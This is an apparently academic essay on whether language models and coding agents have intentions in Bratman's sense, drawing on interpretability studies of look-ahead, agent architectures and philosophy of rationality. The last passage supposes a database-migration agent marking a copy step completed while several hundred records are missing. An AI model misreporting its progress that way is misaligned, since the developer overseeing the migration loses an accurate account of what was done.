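The smaller models that Hanna and Ameisen tested could work out that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog." This resembles means-end incoherence. Language models generally prefer sentences with correct agreement, so the small models may well have something like the belief that "1 dog" requires "is." The verb was also the next word, so the models could not put off choosing it.

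It is less clear that the models had already settled on "1," since they might have computed the answer only after writing the verb. But Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming word even in models that did badly, which suggests that the target was sometimes present and failed to affect the verb. In a person who usually gets this right, that would be a slip. If a state regularly fails to prompt the means to its supposed end, however, we should doubt that it is an intention, as with the man who never tended to look for his tax forms.

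Scoring only the next word can also miss a kind of means-end reasoning. If a model writes "a" when its target word is "accountant," that is an error by the experiment's standard, but the model could still recover by writing "a trained accountant." An agent is means-end coherent if she notices that she has blocked one route to her end and finds another. Researchers would have to let the models continue after a wrong article to look for such recoveries.

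Bratman's requirement also applies to whatever end an agent adopts, but Hanna and Ameisen think language models plan with different mechanisms for different tasks. When they steered models with the features for a noun, the models often wrote the noun but seldom wrote "a" or "an," so representing the end was not enough to produce the means.

They suggest that basic training puts little pressure on networks to develop anything more general. If a network predicts "a" where the text has "an," training penalizes that one prediction and then supplies the correct word, so the network never has to continue from its own mistake. Training that scores a model on text it has written itself may put more pressure on it to plan.

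### A causal test for planning in code

Computer programs offer a clearer case of means and ends than verse, because a wrong step can make the whole program fail. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out a test for planning that applies to both. When a model is about to write its next token, they say that it is planning for a particular later token if some feature at an earlier position meets two criteria:

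- *Future-token encoding:* the later token is among those that the feature most strongly promotes.
- *Precursor influence:* if researchers suppress the feature and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later token changes, and the later token disappears.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token. They withhold a verdict when the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there, or when suppressing the feature produces nonsense, since the intervention may have broken the model.

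They applied the test to Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Given the carrot couplet, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria, and those for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

The researchers then selected 60 short Python problems that the model solved, and reached a verdict on 24. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. In one of them, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, and wrote

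sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1]).

The final 1 makes Python use the second item, since Python counts from zero. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" just before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The comma is a means in a fairly strict sense, because its only use here is to let the sorting instruction follow.

The criteria have weaknesses, though. They count any change to the words in between, even if the original words did not help to reach the target, and this can mislead. In another of the problems, the prompt asked the model to "find the nth tetrahedral number," for which the formula is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Nainani and colleagues traced planning for the 2 in this formula back to a feature at the word "find." But the model had not yet read "tetrahedral" at that point, so the feature could not have been a plan to write this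 formula. Features at later positions may have carried such a plan, but some of the 13 verdicts could rest on features whose removal only disturbs the output.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal, whereas Maar and colleagues say that it is, even in models this small. They disagree partly because their methods differ. Maar and colleagues mostly tested whether models respond to a rhyme that researchers insert, while Nainani and colleagues removed features that the model had computed itself.

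Neither study tested whether a model can detect that a means is missing. The Python problems show, at most, a model working toward a target, as the couplets do.

### The architecture of 1988

In 1988, Bratman and colleagues published a design for an artificial agent that gives a more exact account of how intentions pose problems and exclude options. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a library of recipes, which are beliefs about which actions would achieve which effects. An agent that knows how to reach the airport by bus has a recipe, but it has a plan only if it has decided to take the bus.

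The agent's reasoning goes through these steps:

1. The *means-end reasoner* takes a partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in. It can run at any time, but must run before the plan becomes means-end incoherent.
2. The *opportunity analyzer* proposes further options when the surroundings change. These include ways to avoid a threat.
3. The *compatibility filter* checks each option against the agent's existing plans and passes the compatible ones on to deliberation.
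4. The *override mechanism* runs in parallel and checks for conditions that justify reopening a plan. If an incompatible option meets one of them, deliberation compares it with the action that the agent had intended.
5. *Deliberation* weighs the options that reach it in light of the agent's beliefs and desires. The winner becomes a new intention and joins the agent's plans.

So that filtering takes less computation than deliberation, Bratman and colleagues suggest that the filter could check only whether two actions overlap in time and place, without working out what either is worth. They accept that a filter this simple will make mistakes. A *leaky* filter lets through some incompatible options, and a *clogged* one blocks some compatible ones.

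Their example is a robot called Rosie that repairs computer equipment. The robot has to fix a faulty display and plans to replace the picture tube, so it brings a new one. When it arrives, it finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind. Using the spare is incompatible with using the tube it brought, so the filter excludes that option. Nothing triggers the override, and the robot installs its own tube without comparing the two. This can be the right policy even if the spare is slightly better, because the comparison might take time that the robot needs for other repairs.

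Suppose instead that the robot finds that someone has turned the contrast all the way down. Turning it up is also incompatible with the plan to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the filter excludes that option too. But it would be far cheaper, which triggers the override. The robot then compares the two options and changes its plan.

The override only puts an option back into the comparison. In another version, the robot discovers that the old tube is repairable and reopens the question, but still decides to replace it because a repaired tube would probably break down again soon. Bratman and colleagues point out that if an override reopened a plan only when the change would be worthwhile, the agent could adopt the new option without deliberating. Any useful override will therefore sometimes cause needless deliberation or miss a better option.

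### Excluding an option or outweighing it

An agent can also stick to its plan without a filter, by comparing every option and giving extra weight to what it already intends. These two kinds of agent are often hard to tell apart by their behavior.

Cariani discusses a version of the 1988 design that Pollack and Ringuette tested in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes. Their override readmits a new hole if

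(points for the new hole) − (points for the current hole) > *v*,

where *v* is a threshold that the designer chooses. Suppose that *v* is 20 and the agent is heading for a hole worth 50 points. A hole worth 60 stays excluded, while one worth 80 goes to deliberation.

A second agent has no filter. It compares all the holes, adding a bonus of 20 points to the one it is already heading for. If only points mattered, both agents would always make the same choice. The first would exclude the 60-point hole without comparing it, and the second would find that 60 is less than 70. Their choices can differ only if deliberation includes a factor that the override leaves out, such as distance. The second agent might switch if the 60-point hole were right beside it, but the first would carry on because it never works out how good the nearby hole is.

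Cariani's own proposal depends on this kind of difference. He argues that an override that compared the options' overall desirability would take nearly as much effort as deliberation. He proposes that an agent instead reconsider when an incompatible option is good enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort.

For a network, the distinction between outweighing and filtering depends on whether the merits of an incompatible option affect later computation. If they do, but the target's influence is stronger, the target outweighs the option. A target that acts as a filter would stop those merits from counting before the network compares the options. It would leave compatible options alone, and removing it would readmit the excluded ones. To match the 1988 design fully, the network would also need an override.

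Strict exclusion is unusual in these networks. The final output gives every token some probability, and attention gives some weight to every position it can draw on:

weight of position *j* = exp(*m*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*m*ᵢ),

where *m*ⱼ measures how well the query matches the key at position *j*. A poor match makes the weight tiny, but never zero. A filter in a network might therefore have to reduce an option's influence to almost nothing instead of removing it. That would be close enough to Bratman's design if the remaining influence were too weak to affect the result. It would not be enough for the target to make every incompatible option somewhat less likely, since outweighing does that too.

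The nearest published result to a filter comes from Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They found that when language models pick out the items in a list that meet a condition, such as "is a fruit," a small number of attention heads encode that condition in their queries. The researchers could extract this representation and reuse it on other lists, including lists in a different format or language. In some situations, the models instead checked the items in advance and stored the result with each one.

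Either method could serve as a compatibility filter if the condition were consistency with the network's earlier choices. But the condition that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied comes from the task in the prompt. The experiments show that a network can select items by a condition, but not that it uses its own earlier choices to exclude options.

One of the Python problems gives some evidence of outweighing. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Gemma 2 failed to compute tetrahedral numbers. Nainani and colleagues found features for the "2" in the correct formula and others for a minus sign, which led to the wrong formula 1 + 2(*n* − 1). When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. So in the unmodified model, neither candidate had excluded the other, and the wrong one had more influence. The version trained to follow instructions planned only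 for "2." It may have filtered out the minus sign, or the minus sign may never have been a candidate.

### An experiment with "is" and "are"

Hanna and Ameisen's dog problem would suit an experiment that separates filtering from outweighing. The prompt is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there," and the largest Qwen-3 model they studied usually continues with "is 1." If the model has settled on "1 dog," it should exclude "are" but not "remains," since "there remains 1 dog" is also correct.

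Researchers would strengthen either "are" or "remains" and measure how much its log odds against "is" rose. They would do this once with the features for "1" intact and once with those features removed. They would have to strengthen the option in an early layer, since no filter could block a change to the final scores. Suppose that the change they make is large enough to raise the log odds by 2 when the features for "1" are absent. Filtering and outweighing then predict different results:

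| Option strengthened | "1" removed | "1" present and outweighs "are" | "1" present and filters out "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | +2 | +2 | about 0 |
| "remains" | +2 | +2 | +2 |

If the target only outweighs "are," then "are" starts lower but still gains the full 2. If the target filters out "are," the gain disappears. Testing "remains" as well would distinguish a filter from general resistance to change, because general resistance would reduce the effect for both words.

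A network might instead compare the two verbs first and then suppress the weaker one. The final output could look the same as with a filter, so the researchers would also have to follow the effect of strengthening "are" through the layers. If it still activated features for what might come after "are", such as a larger number, the network would probably have evaluated the option before rejecting it. With a filter, the effect should fade before it reaches those features.

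They should also check that the model can readmit "are." If the prompt adds that one of the dogs has come back, there are two dogs, and a model that still excluded "are" would be too rigid to count as committed.

None of the published experiments described so far makes this comparison. Hanna and Ameisen removed and strengthened the features for the target, but did not test how the target changes the effect of strengthening an incompatible option. The evidence from Gemma 2 and the "rabbit" and "habit" features shows that rival options can remain active together, which favors outweighing over filtering in those cases. This evidence does not rule out filters for options that are more clearly incompatible with the target, such as words that would make a sentence ungrammatical.

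### The objection from reinforcement learning

Some philosophers doubt that planning starts from an intention at all. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, criticizes Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning, an approach in which agents learn the value of actions from their outcomes. In the *model-based* version, they also learn how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. They can then plan by simulating a series of actions before taking any. For a choice with two stages, the value of a first action *a* is

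value(*a*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *a*) × max_b value(*b* in *s*),

where *s* is a situation that *a* might lead to and *b* is an action available there.

Suppose the woman is choosing between the library and the museum, and she can walk to the museum. She values an afternoon at the museum at 8 and one at the library at 10 if she can drive. There is a 50 percent chance her brother has taken the car. If he has, her best option is the bus, which would leave her so little time at the library that the trip would be worth only 4. The expected value of going to the library is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so she chooses the museum. She had to think about how she would get to the library before she could decide whether to go.

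The paper argues that this undermines two of Bratman's claims. One is that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation. If planning is the simulation of future decisions and their outcomes, then deliberation is part of planning, and an intention can at best form at the same time as planning. The other is that an intention prompts a switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. A simulated series of actions contains both the steps and the outcome, so an agent that selects a series selects both at once. The paper applies this even to details such as the angle of someone's arm as she reaches for a drink.

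Bratman's best reply is that his theory allows for all of this thinking before a decision. In the 1988 design, recipes for reaching the library are among the agent's beliefs, and the agent is free to use them when deliberating. Forming an intention to go to the library ends deliberation about whether to go, but the agent may still have to deliberate about how to get there, as Bratman does when he compares the cab with the bus. The paper uses "planning" to mean the thinking that leads to a decision, while Bratman is mainly interested in what a plan does after an agent adopts it.

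This leaves a disagreement about whether agents need a lasting state once the simulation is over. An agent that ran a new simulation before every step would not need one. Bratman would reply that people don't have time for this, and that they often must commit before the details are clear, as he does when he books his flight. The paper mentions a partial answer from reinforcement learning, where an agent can choose a bundle of small actions as a unit. But an agent usually follows such a bundle until it reaches a stopping point, which already looks a little like commitment.

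At the same conference, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) defended a view closer to Bratman's. It considers someone who has to do something burdensome before Friday. She can put it off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the longer she waits, the greater the risk that she never does it. According to psychological research the paper cites, people in this position can plan to act early in the week and then do so.

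This is a problem for an agent that only ever decides what to do next. Suppose she rates how bad the task feels as 5 when it is at least a day away and 8 on the day itself, and adds 1 for the extra risk of each day's delay. On Sunday, Monday looks like the best day. But on Monday, acting at once rates 8 and waiting until Tuesday seems to rate only 6, so she waits. She faces the same choice on Tuesday, and ends up acting on Thursday, when she can wait no longer. If she had formed an intention on Sunday and not reconsidered it, she would have acted on Monday.

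The paper considers three ways in which reinforcement learning might explain acting early:

- The person's choice shows that acting early was not really costly to her compared with her other options.
- She works out that delaying costs too much in the long run, and adopts a policy that makes her act early.
- She simulates acting early and links the steps together, so that she later treats them as a unit.

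It argues that none of these is satisfactory, because memory in such models supplies only information about the world and past events, whereas people also need to retain a commitment to a future action. The argument is convincing against the first explanation, which leaves the person no temptation to resist. The other two are more promising than the paper allows. But if a policy or a linked series of steps keeps the person from reconsidering on Monday, it does much of what Bratman expects of an intention. A reinforcement learning model that relied on either would include something like an intention, so it could no longer be used to show that agents do without one.

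The dispute affects how much look-ahead can establish about networks. Leela represents its third move while it selects its first, and Qwen-3 represents "accountant" while it selects "an." Both cases fit the idea that agents choose means and ends together, and both could belong to deliberation on Bratman's view. To show that a network reasons from an intention, researchers would have to find that it first settles on an end and then uses that end to look for means or exclude options.

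## Whether part of a system can meet conditions written for an agent

Bratman wrote his conditions for agents, such as the woman who plans to go to the library. A critic can object that nothing inside a language model is even a candidate for meeting these conditions:

1. Settling a question, looking for means and turning down options are things that agents do.
2. The "rabbit" features are part of a network, and no part of a network does these things.
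3. Asking whether the features meet Bratman's conditions is therefore a category mistake, like asking whether the woman's left hand has read the book it is holding.

The premises are true. When the woman intends to go to the library, no cell in her brain intends to go there. But the conclusion follows only if the features themselves must do the intending, and a functionalist doesn't have to claim this. A number in a bank's database makes it true that a customer has $500, although the number has no money. In the same way, the features might make it true that the whole system intends to end the line with "rabbit." Philosophers call a state that does this a *realizer*.

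### What the rest of the system has to do

A number in a bank's records counts as money only because of what the bank, its customers and the courts do with it, so the same number typed into a school exercise is not money. Whether a mechanism realizes an intention likewise depends on its surroundings, and each of the five tests requires something different of them.

| Test | What the rest of the system needs |
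|---|---|
| 1. Settling | Later computation that starts from the choice |
| 2. Stability | A way to respond to important news and ignore minor news |
| 3. Means-end coherence | Something like beliefs about what leads to the target, and a process that uses them |
| 4. Consistency | Other intentions, and beliefs, that could clash with this one |
| 5. Filtering | A comparison of options from which this state can exclude some |

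A system with a single intention trivially meets the weak version of the consistency condition, as long as what it intends is possible. Testing for consistency is informative only when the system has several intentions and tends to revise them when they clash.

Two of the tests also refer to beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews attempts to find them. Researchers typically train a probe to sort true sentences from false ones using only a model's internal activity. One early probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences with negations, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Researchers later found a more general pattern in larger models and could change whether a model treated a statement as true.

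Friedman and Duede point out that even a successful probe may have detected what Bratman calls *acceptance* rather than belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for practical purposes. The woman may believe that the library closes at six but plan as if it closed at five, because arriving late would waste the trip. What she accepts depends on what is at stake, while her belief stays the same. If a model accepts things without believing them, the claims its intentions have to fit could change from one conversation to the next.

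The reply also requires saying what the whole system is. The same network may be running thousands of conversations at once, and writing "rabbit" in one doesn't commit it to anything in the others. A single running conversation is a better candidate. It includes the cache, the text so far and the program that samples each word, so the random draw now happens inside the agent. But this doesn't show that the agent has settled on a word in advance, because a system that leaves the choice of "rabbit" to the final draw is undecided until then, wherever one puts its boundary.

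### Criticism and malfunction

The normative reading of the tests seems to raise the category problem again. People can fairly criticize someone who neglects the means to her end, but when a small model writes "there are 1 dog," the circuit that chose the verb has at most malfunctioned, and nobody criticizes it.

The contrast between criticism and malfunction is less sharp than it looks. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), imagines someone who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she has to make an offer, but has no intention of making one. Raz thinks she is irrational even if buying the car is a bad idea and her failure leaves her better off, because the failure reveals "an executive defect in the agent." On this view, which he takes partly from Bratman, to criticize her is to point out a malfunction. It matters that the malfunctioning capacity is her ability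 to respond to what she sees as reasons, which Raz considers fundamental to being a person.

A person can be irrational because a part of her has malfunctioned. Suppose the woman fails to claim the car by noon because some connection in her brain malfunctioned. She was means-end incoherent, and the criticism applies only to her, not to the connection. So the normative reading requires a whole system that can recognize a missing means as a fault and correct it, but it doesn't require that a circuit within that system be open to criticism.

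A chatbot will often correct "there are 1 dog" when a user points out the mistake. This takes further passes, so any capacity to respond to the criticism belongs to the conversation rather than to the pass that produced the error. The correction is also weak evidence of such a capacity, because an apology and a corrected sentence usually follow a complaint in text. Better evidence would be a model that noticed the missing means without prompting and fixed the omission because of the end it was pursuing, but the couplet experiments did not test for this.

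### Whether the norms have force of their own

Raz also doubts that there is any special norm about means and ends. His main target is the view, which John Broome once held, that a person ought either to take the means or to give up the end. Raz argues roughly as follows:

- Suppose a burglar ought not to intend to rob the library while failing to get a crowbar, which he needs for the job.
- He can comply by getting the crowbar or by giving up the robbery.
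- He therefore has a reason to do either, though once he has done one, he no longer has this reason to do the other.
- So merely deciding to rob the library has given him a reason to get a crowbar.

Raz and Broome both find this conclusion unacceptable. Raz infers that there is no such separate requirement. When people are irrational about means, they violate general standards for forming beliefs and intentions.

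In a reply to his critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz adds that someone can have an end and intend none of the means without yet being irrational. A smoker may have the goal of quitting and believe that the only way is to stop at once, but still be working up the nerve to do it. This is a problem for Broome's claim that people must intend whatever they believe to be necessary, but not for Bratman's condition, which applies only when the agent believes that she has to settle on the means now.

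Niko Kolodny questions whether people ought to be coherent in any respect. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections as special cases of this broader worry. On Kolodny's account, demands for coherence seem to have force on a person because, as she sees it, she already has reasons to do what they require. *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* argues that this account fails to explain why rationality seems normative.

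Others have tried to derive the norm from the need for consistent beliefs. On R. Jay Wallace's version, which Raz discusses, the woman who does not intend to claim the car has three beliefs that cannot all be true. She believes that she can drive to the library, that she can do so only if she intends to claim the car, and that she does not intend to claim it. Raz replies that one false belief hardly explains what is wrong with her. A false belief that something is possible usually does harm by leading people to attempt it, but her problem is that she is not attempting it.

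In *Intention, Belief, and Instrumental Rationality* (2009), Bratman objects to this kind of account because people can be wrong about what they intend. If the woman mistakenly thinks she has already decided to claim the car, her beliefs are consistent, but she still lacks an intention that her plan requires. He concludes that the norm applies directly to intentions. His objection matters for language models because, as Friedman and Duede note, the models' descriptions of their own workings are often misleading. A model could describe a coherent plan while the states that drive its output are incoherent.

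If Raz or Kolodny is right, people fall under no special norm of means-end coherence, so a network that falls under none isn't missing anything people have. The network would still need a general capacity to respond to reasons before it could count as irrational. All sides can agree that intentions normally dispose people to look for means, so the dispositional reading is a less disputed basis for comparing networks with people.

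### Motor intentions

People also have forward-looking states that guide action but don't meet most of Bratman's conditions. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes three levels of intention. A woman who decides at breakfast to drive to the library in the afternoon has a *distal* intention. That afternoon, she has a *proximal* intention to pick up the car keys now. A *motor* intention then controls the details of the movement, such as how far her fingers open.

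When a woman reaches for her keys, her fingers adjust to their size before she touches them, much as Qwen-3 produces "an" to fit "accountant" before it produces that word. Her grip also adapts if the keys slide across the table, so the motor state serves its target flexibly. But she never considered how far to open her fingers, and the motor state doesn't lead her to deliberate about means or keep options out of her deliberation. By Bratman's standards, it isn't strictly an intention and can be called one only because it serves something she does intend.

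Motor intentions give little support to the realizer reply, since they carry out the woman's plan instead of making it true that she has one. At breakfast she already intends to go to the library, before any motor state for picking up the keys exists.

However, a state's closeness to the action is not enough reason to dismiss it. In *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, Brozzo (2021) argues that planning an action and carrying it out do not require two kinds of intention. If someone intends to raise her arm in ten minutes, the same intention moves her to raise it once she realizes that the time has passed. A swimmer's intention to cross the English Channel has to last until she reaches the other side, or she would stop. Her intention to use the breaststroke also keeps its planning role while she swims. It settles how she will swim, and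 she can reconsider if she tires too soon.

Brozzo's argument removes the objection that looking ahead a few words is part of carrying out the line, not planning it. But the swimmer in her example can change her stroke because of something she learns on the way. To support the same conclusion about a network, researchers would have to show that the state at the line break can still be revised while the model writes.

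### Why human intentions sustain themselves

Peter Carruthers's work gives the realizer reply a better human example. He asks what makes intentions resist reconsideration in the way Bratman describes. Carruthers, in *The Will*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, names several causes, none of which is itself an agent:

- Someone who values being steadfast may feel a desire to do what she intended.
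- Obstacles to a goal feel bad, so a person who notices that an option would frustrate her plan is less inclined to consider it.
- An active intention directs attention and memory towards whatever helps to carry it out, and attention suppresses its competitors.
- An active motor plan suppresses rival movements, and each more detailed choice suppresses its own rivals.

Suppose a student intends to study for a test but wants to play a video game. On Carruthers's account, a group of cells in the prefrontal cortex becomes active when he remembers the test. This activity directs his attention to the textbook and weakens thoughts of the game. As the prefrontal cortex matures, this suppression becomes stronger and he finds it easier to keep studying. The cells help explain why the student sticks to his intention, but they don't themselves intend to study.

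If Carruthers is right, part of a system can play a role that belongs to the whole agent's intention. His account also suggests looking in a network for a chosen option that actively suppresses its rivals. In a language model's attention mechanism, a higher-scoring position outweighs its rivals without filtering them out. The weights always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If two positions match a query equally well, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one match score by 2 changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, although the rival's score is the same. If the rival's score then rises by 1, its weight goes up to 0.27, and that gain still counts in full on the log-odds scale.

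Carruthers also holds that intentions have no intrinsic degrees of strength, though one person's willpower may be greater than another's. Features do have degrees, and researchers routinely multiply their activity by five or more. This doesn't rule features out as realizers of intentions. The voltage in a computer's memory varies continuously but is read as either 0 or 1. For a feature to realize an intention in this way, the rest of the network would have to respond to it as settled once its activity passed some level. There is little sign of such a threshold in the rival rhymes of the carrot couplet.

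### A definition that requires much less

The question of whether a circuit can intend barely arises on a less demanding notion of intention. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define the intention *with which* an agent acts and distinguish it from an intention for the future. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

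Suppose the woman drives to the library to return a book. Returning it is worth 10 to her and the drive itself is worth -2, so the trip is worth 8. Staying at home is worth 0, but would be worth 10 if someone guaranteed the book's return. She therefore drives intending to return the book. She also uses gas, but a guarantee that the gas would disappear anyway would not make staying at home any better, so using gas is a side effect.

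In the formal version, an agent follows a policy *π* and could have followed another policy *π*′. It intends the outcomes *Y* if

E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π*′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under *π*],

where *U* is how good the result is for the agent and E is the expected value. *Y* must contain nothing unnecessary, which keeps side effects out. The full definition also fixes each outcome only in particular circumstances, so that an agent does not intend results that would have come about whatever it did.

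Because an AI system's values are hard to observe, Ward and colleagues add a behavioral test, in which one guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments on a video game in which an agent is supposed to collect a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level kept running there even when researchers put the coin in front of it. By this test, it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so the test counts getting the coin as something it intended.

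Ward and colleagues also instructed GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana." It stopped giving hints about yellow fruit if the user said "banana" unprompted, but continued if the user said "apple." When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey," it first tried to make the user say "monkey." Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent that intends an end also intends the steps it takes to reach that end, which is part of what Bratman means by means-end reasoning.

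Leela would probably pass this test when it sacrifices a knight. If a quiet move were guaranteed to lead to the same checkmate, the sacrifice would have no advantage. Leela starts afresh on every move, but this doesn't matter because the definition requires neither stability nor a filter. Ward and colleagues say their behavioral version covers "a very broad range of systems" and becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent. Taken literally, it would seem to cover a thermostat, because a thermostat switches off the heating when something else keeps the room warm.

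The thinner definition also counts the goals of guiding desires as intended. Suppose that each shot by Bratman's player with two linked targets would succeed 30 percent of the time if the other game didn't interfere. The player wins the reward when exactly one shot is good, so trying for both targets wins 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the time, and trying only for target 2 wins 30 percent of the time. If target 1 were still hit whenever the two-handed attempt would have hit it, the player could try only for target 2 and win 30 + 21 = 51 percent of the time, which is at least as good as trying for both. By this definition, the player therefore intends to hit target 1, and by the same reasoning target 2. Bratman holds that the player intends to hit neither.

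So a network can pass the thinner test while remaining undecided in Bratman's sense, and it can also fail the test. If a prompt promised that an editor would correct every article, a model that wrote "an" to get the grammar right would no longer have a reason to prefer it to "a." A model that kept writing "an" anyway would resemble the agent that ran past the coin.

### Matching features to psychological roles

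Friedman and Duede doubt that looking inside a network is the right way to find intentions. They criticize a common method in which researchers list the marks of a mental state, find a representation that has them and conclude that the model has the state. In their view, many different states would have all the listed marks, and researchers can tell them apart only by observing behavior in a wide range of situations.

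They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields that help them navigate in the dark, and they adjust these fields when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that these broad signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produce narrow ones. The researchers discovered a mechanism that filters narrow signals only when they tried using them.

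On intention, Friedman and Duede respond to Williams's argument that rival rhymes show a lack of commitment. People often keep a Plan B in mind, and they may carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available. The woman might take her tennis shoes to the library in case it is closed. A rival rhyme that stays active and affects the line could be a backup of this kind.

This is a good objection to treating active rivals as proof that a model has not settled. It doesn't show that the model has settled, because an undecided model would have active rivals too. If "habit" is only a backup, the model should keep "rabbit" when "habit" is strengthened slightly, but abandon "rabbit" when told that word is unavailable. The wording of the carrot couplet is inconclusive, because only the opening words of the second line suit both endings.

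Friedman and Duede are also right that the same internal state can have different roles in different situations. The "rabbit" features play one role when the model reads a couplet and another when it writes one, and a list of the words they promote wouldn't show the difference. But behavior isn't always enough either, because filtering and outweighing can lead to the same choices, as the two Tileworld agents illustrate. To tell filtering from outweighing, an experimenter has to know which factor to vary, and looking inside the agent is a good way to find out.

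The two approaches work best together. The proposed experiment with editor's notes, for example, combines a change in the situation with a change inside the network. Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing. They list four things to vary: a model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. Changing the last two can turn a model that writes a couplet into one that keeps notes and works on a task for hours, which gives researchers far more opportunity to observe a commitment.

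## How scaffolded agents store and use a plan

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic that gives a language model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, and can keep the model working on one task for many steps. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls the program around the model the *harness*. The harness provides the tools, manages the text that the model receives, and lets a plan outlast a single forward pass.

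### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a cycle that every session follows:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model responds with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both.
3. The harness runs the tools and adds the results to the conversation.
4. The model reads the results and responds again. This continues until it gives a response that requests no tools, which ends the loop.

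In *plan mode*, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the model explores the project and proposes a plan, and the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves the plan. (This block doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user has allowed permission checks to be bypassed.) Some models also keep a to-do list while they work. They mark each item as pending, in progress or completed, and can delete items they no longer need.

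A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The hidden states that the model computed from those messages are lost too, because the messages are no longer part of its input. So a state like the "rabbit" state at the line break can't carry a plan through a long task by itself, and the plan has to be kept as text.

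One solution is to keep important text in a file. Claude Code sends the project's standing instructions with every request, so summarizing the conversation doesn't remove them. OpenAI recommends keeping the plan itself in a file. *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* contains a template very similar to one that, according to the company, let its Codex agent work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The agent has to update the file with its progress, discoveries and reasons for its decisions, so that work can restart from the file alone.

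Designers also choose how far ahead an agent commits. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) contrasts systems that write a whole plan at the start, and revise it when they meet an obstacle, with systems that decide one step at a time. Planning everything at the start leads to failed actions when an assumption is wrong, while deciding step by step requires more calls to the model.

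### Moving a library's records to a new database

Suppose that a developer asks an agent to move a public library's loan records from SQLite, a database stored in a single file, to PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate server. She wants to be able to switch back for a month if anything goes wrong. The agent writes a plan with six steps, and she approves it:

1. Find all the code that uses the old database.
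2. Create matching tables in the new one.
3. Copy the records.
4. Rewrite the program's queries.
5. Run the tests.
6. Switch the program over and delete the old database.

The agent adds a note that it will change only database code, so that if a test fails, the move is the likely cause.

At step 3, PostgreSQL rejects several hundred records because they contain impossible dates, such as February 30, which SQLite had accepted. At step 4, the agent finds a slow search function that it could rewrite in a few minutes. The table shows what could determine how the agent handles these events.

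| Test | What the harness enforces | What the written plan supplies | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settling | No edits until the developer approves the plan | A record of the decision | Working from the plan instead of comparing databases again |
| 2. Stability | Little, unless the developer sets a goal for the session | The same steps at each turn, until someone changes them | Dealing with the bad dates without reopening the whole move |
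| 3. Means-end coherence | The error message reaches the model | An unfinished step 3 | Looking for another way to copy the records |
| 4. Consistency | Nothing | Step 6, where the model can compare it with the request | Noticing that step 6 would prevent switching back |
| 5. Filtering | A possible block on editing the search function | The note about changing only database code | Leaving the rewrite out of its deliberation |

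The developer's approval settles the plan in the sense that the harness now allows edits, but the model could still reconsider on every turn whether PostgreSQL was the right choice.

The bad dates give the agent reason to reconsider how to copy the records, but little reason to abandon the move. An agent with a stable plan would correct the dates or set those records aside, then carry on. Little in the software makes an agent do this, and the written plan is easy to alter. Agent Client Protocol's *Agent plan*, part of a standard for connecting coding agents to other programs, requires the agent to send its complete list of steps with every update. The receiving program must then replace the old list with the new one. If the model left out step 5, the new plan would no longer include the tests.

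The agent does best on means-end coherence. The couplet experiments never blocked a network's usual method to see whether it would look for another, but the database error does block the agent's. The agent can then inspect the rejected records, write a short program to repair them and try again, and its search for a means is visible in the conversation. However, it could also mark step 3 as completed with several hundred records missing, because the model sets the status itself.

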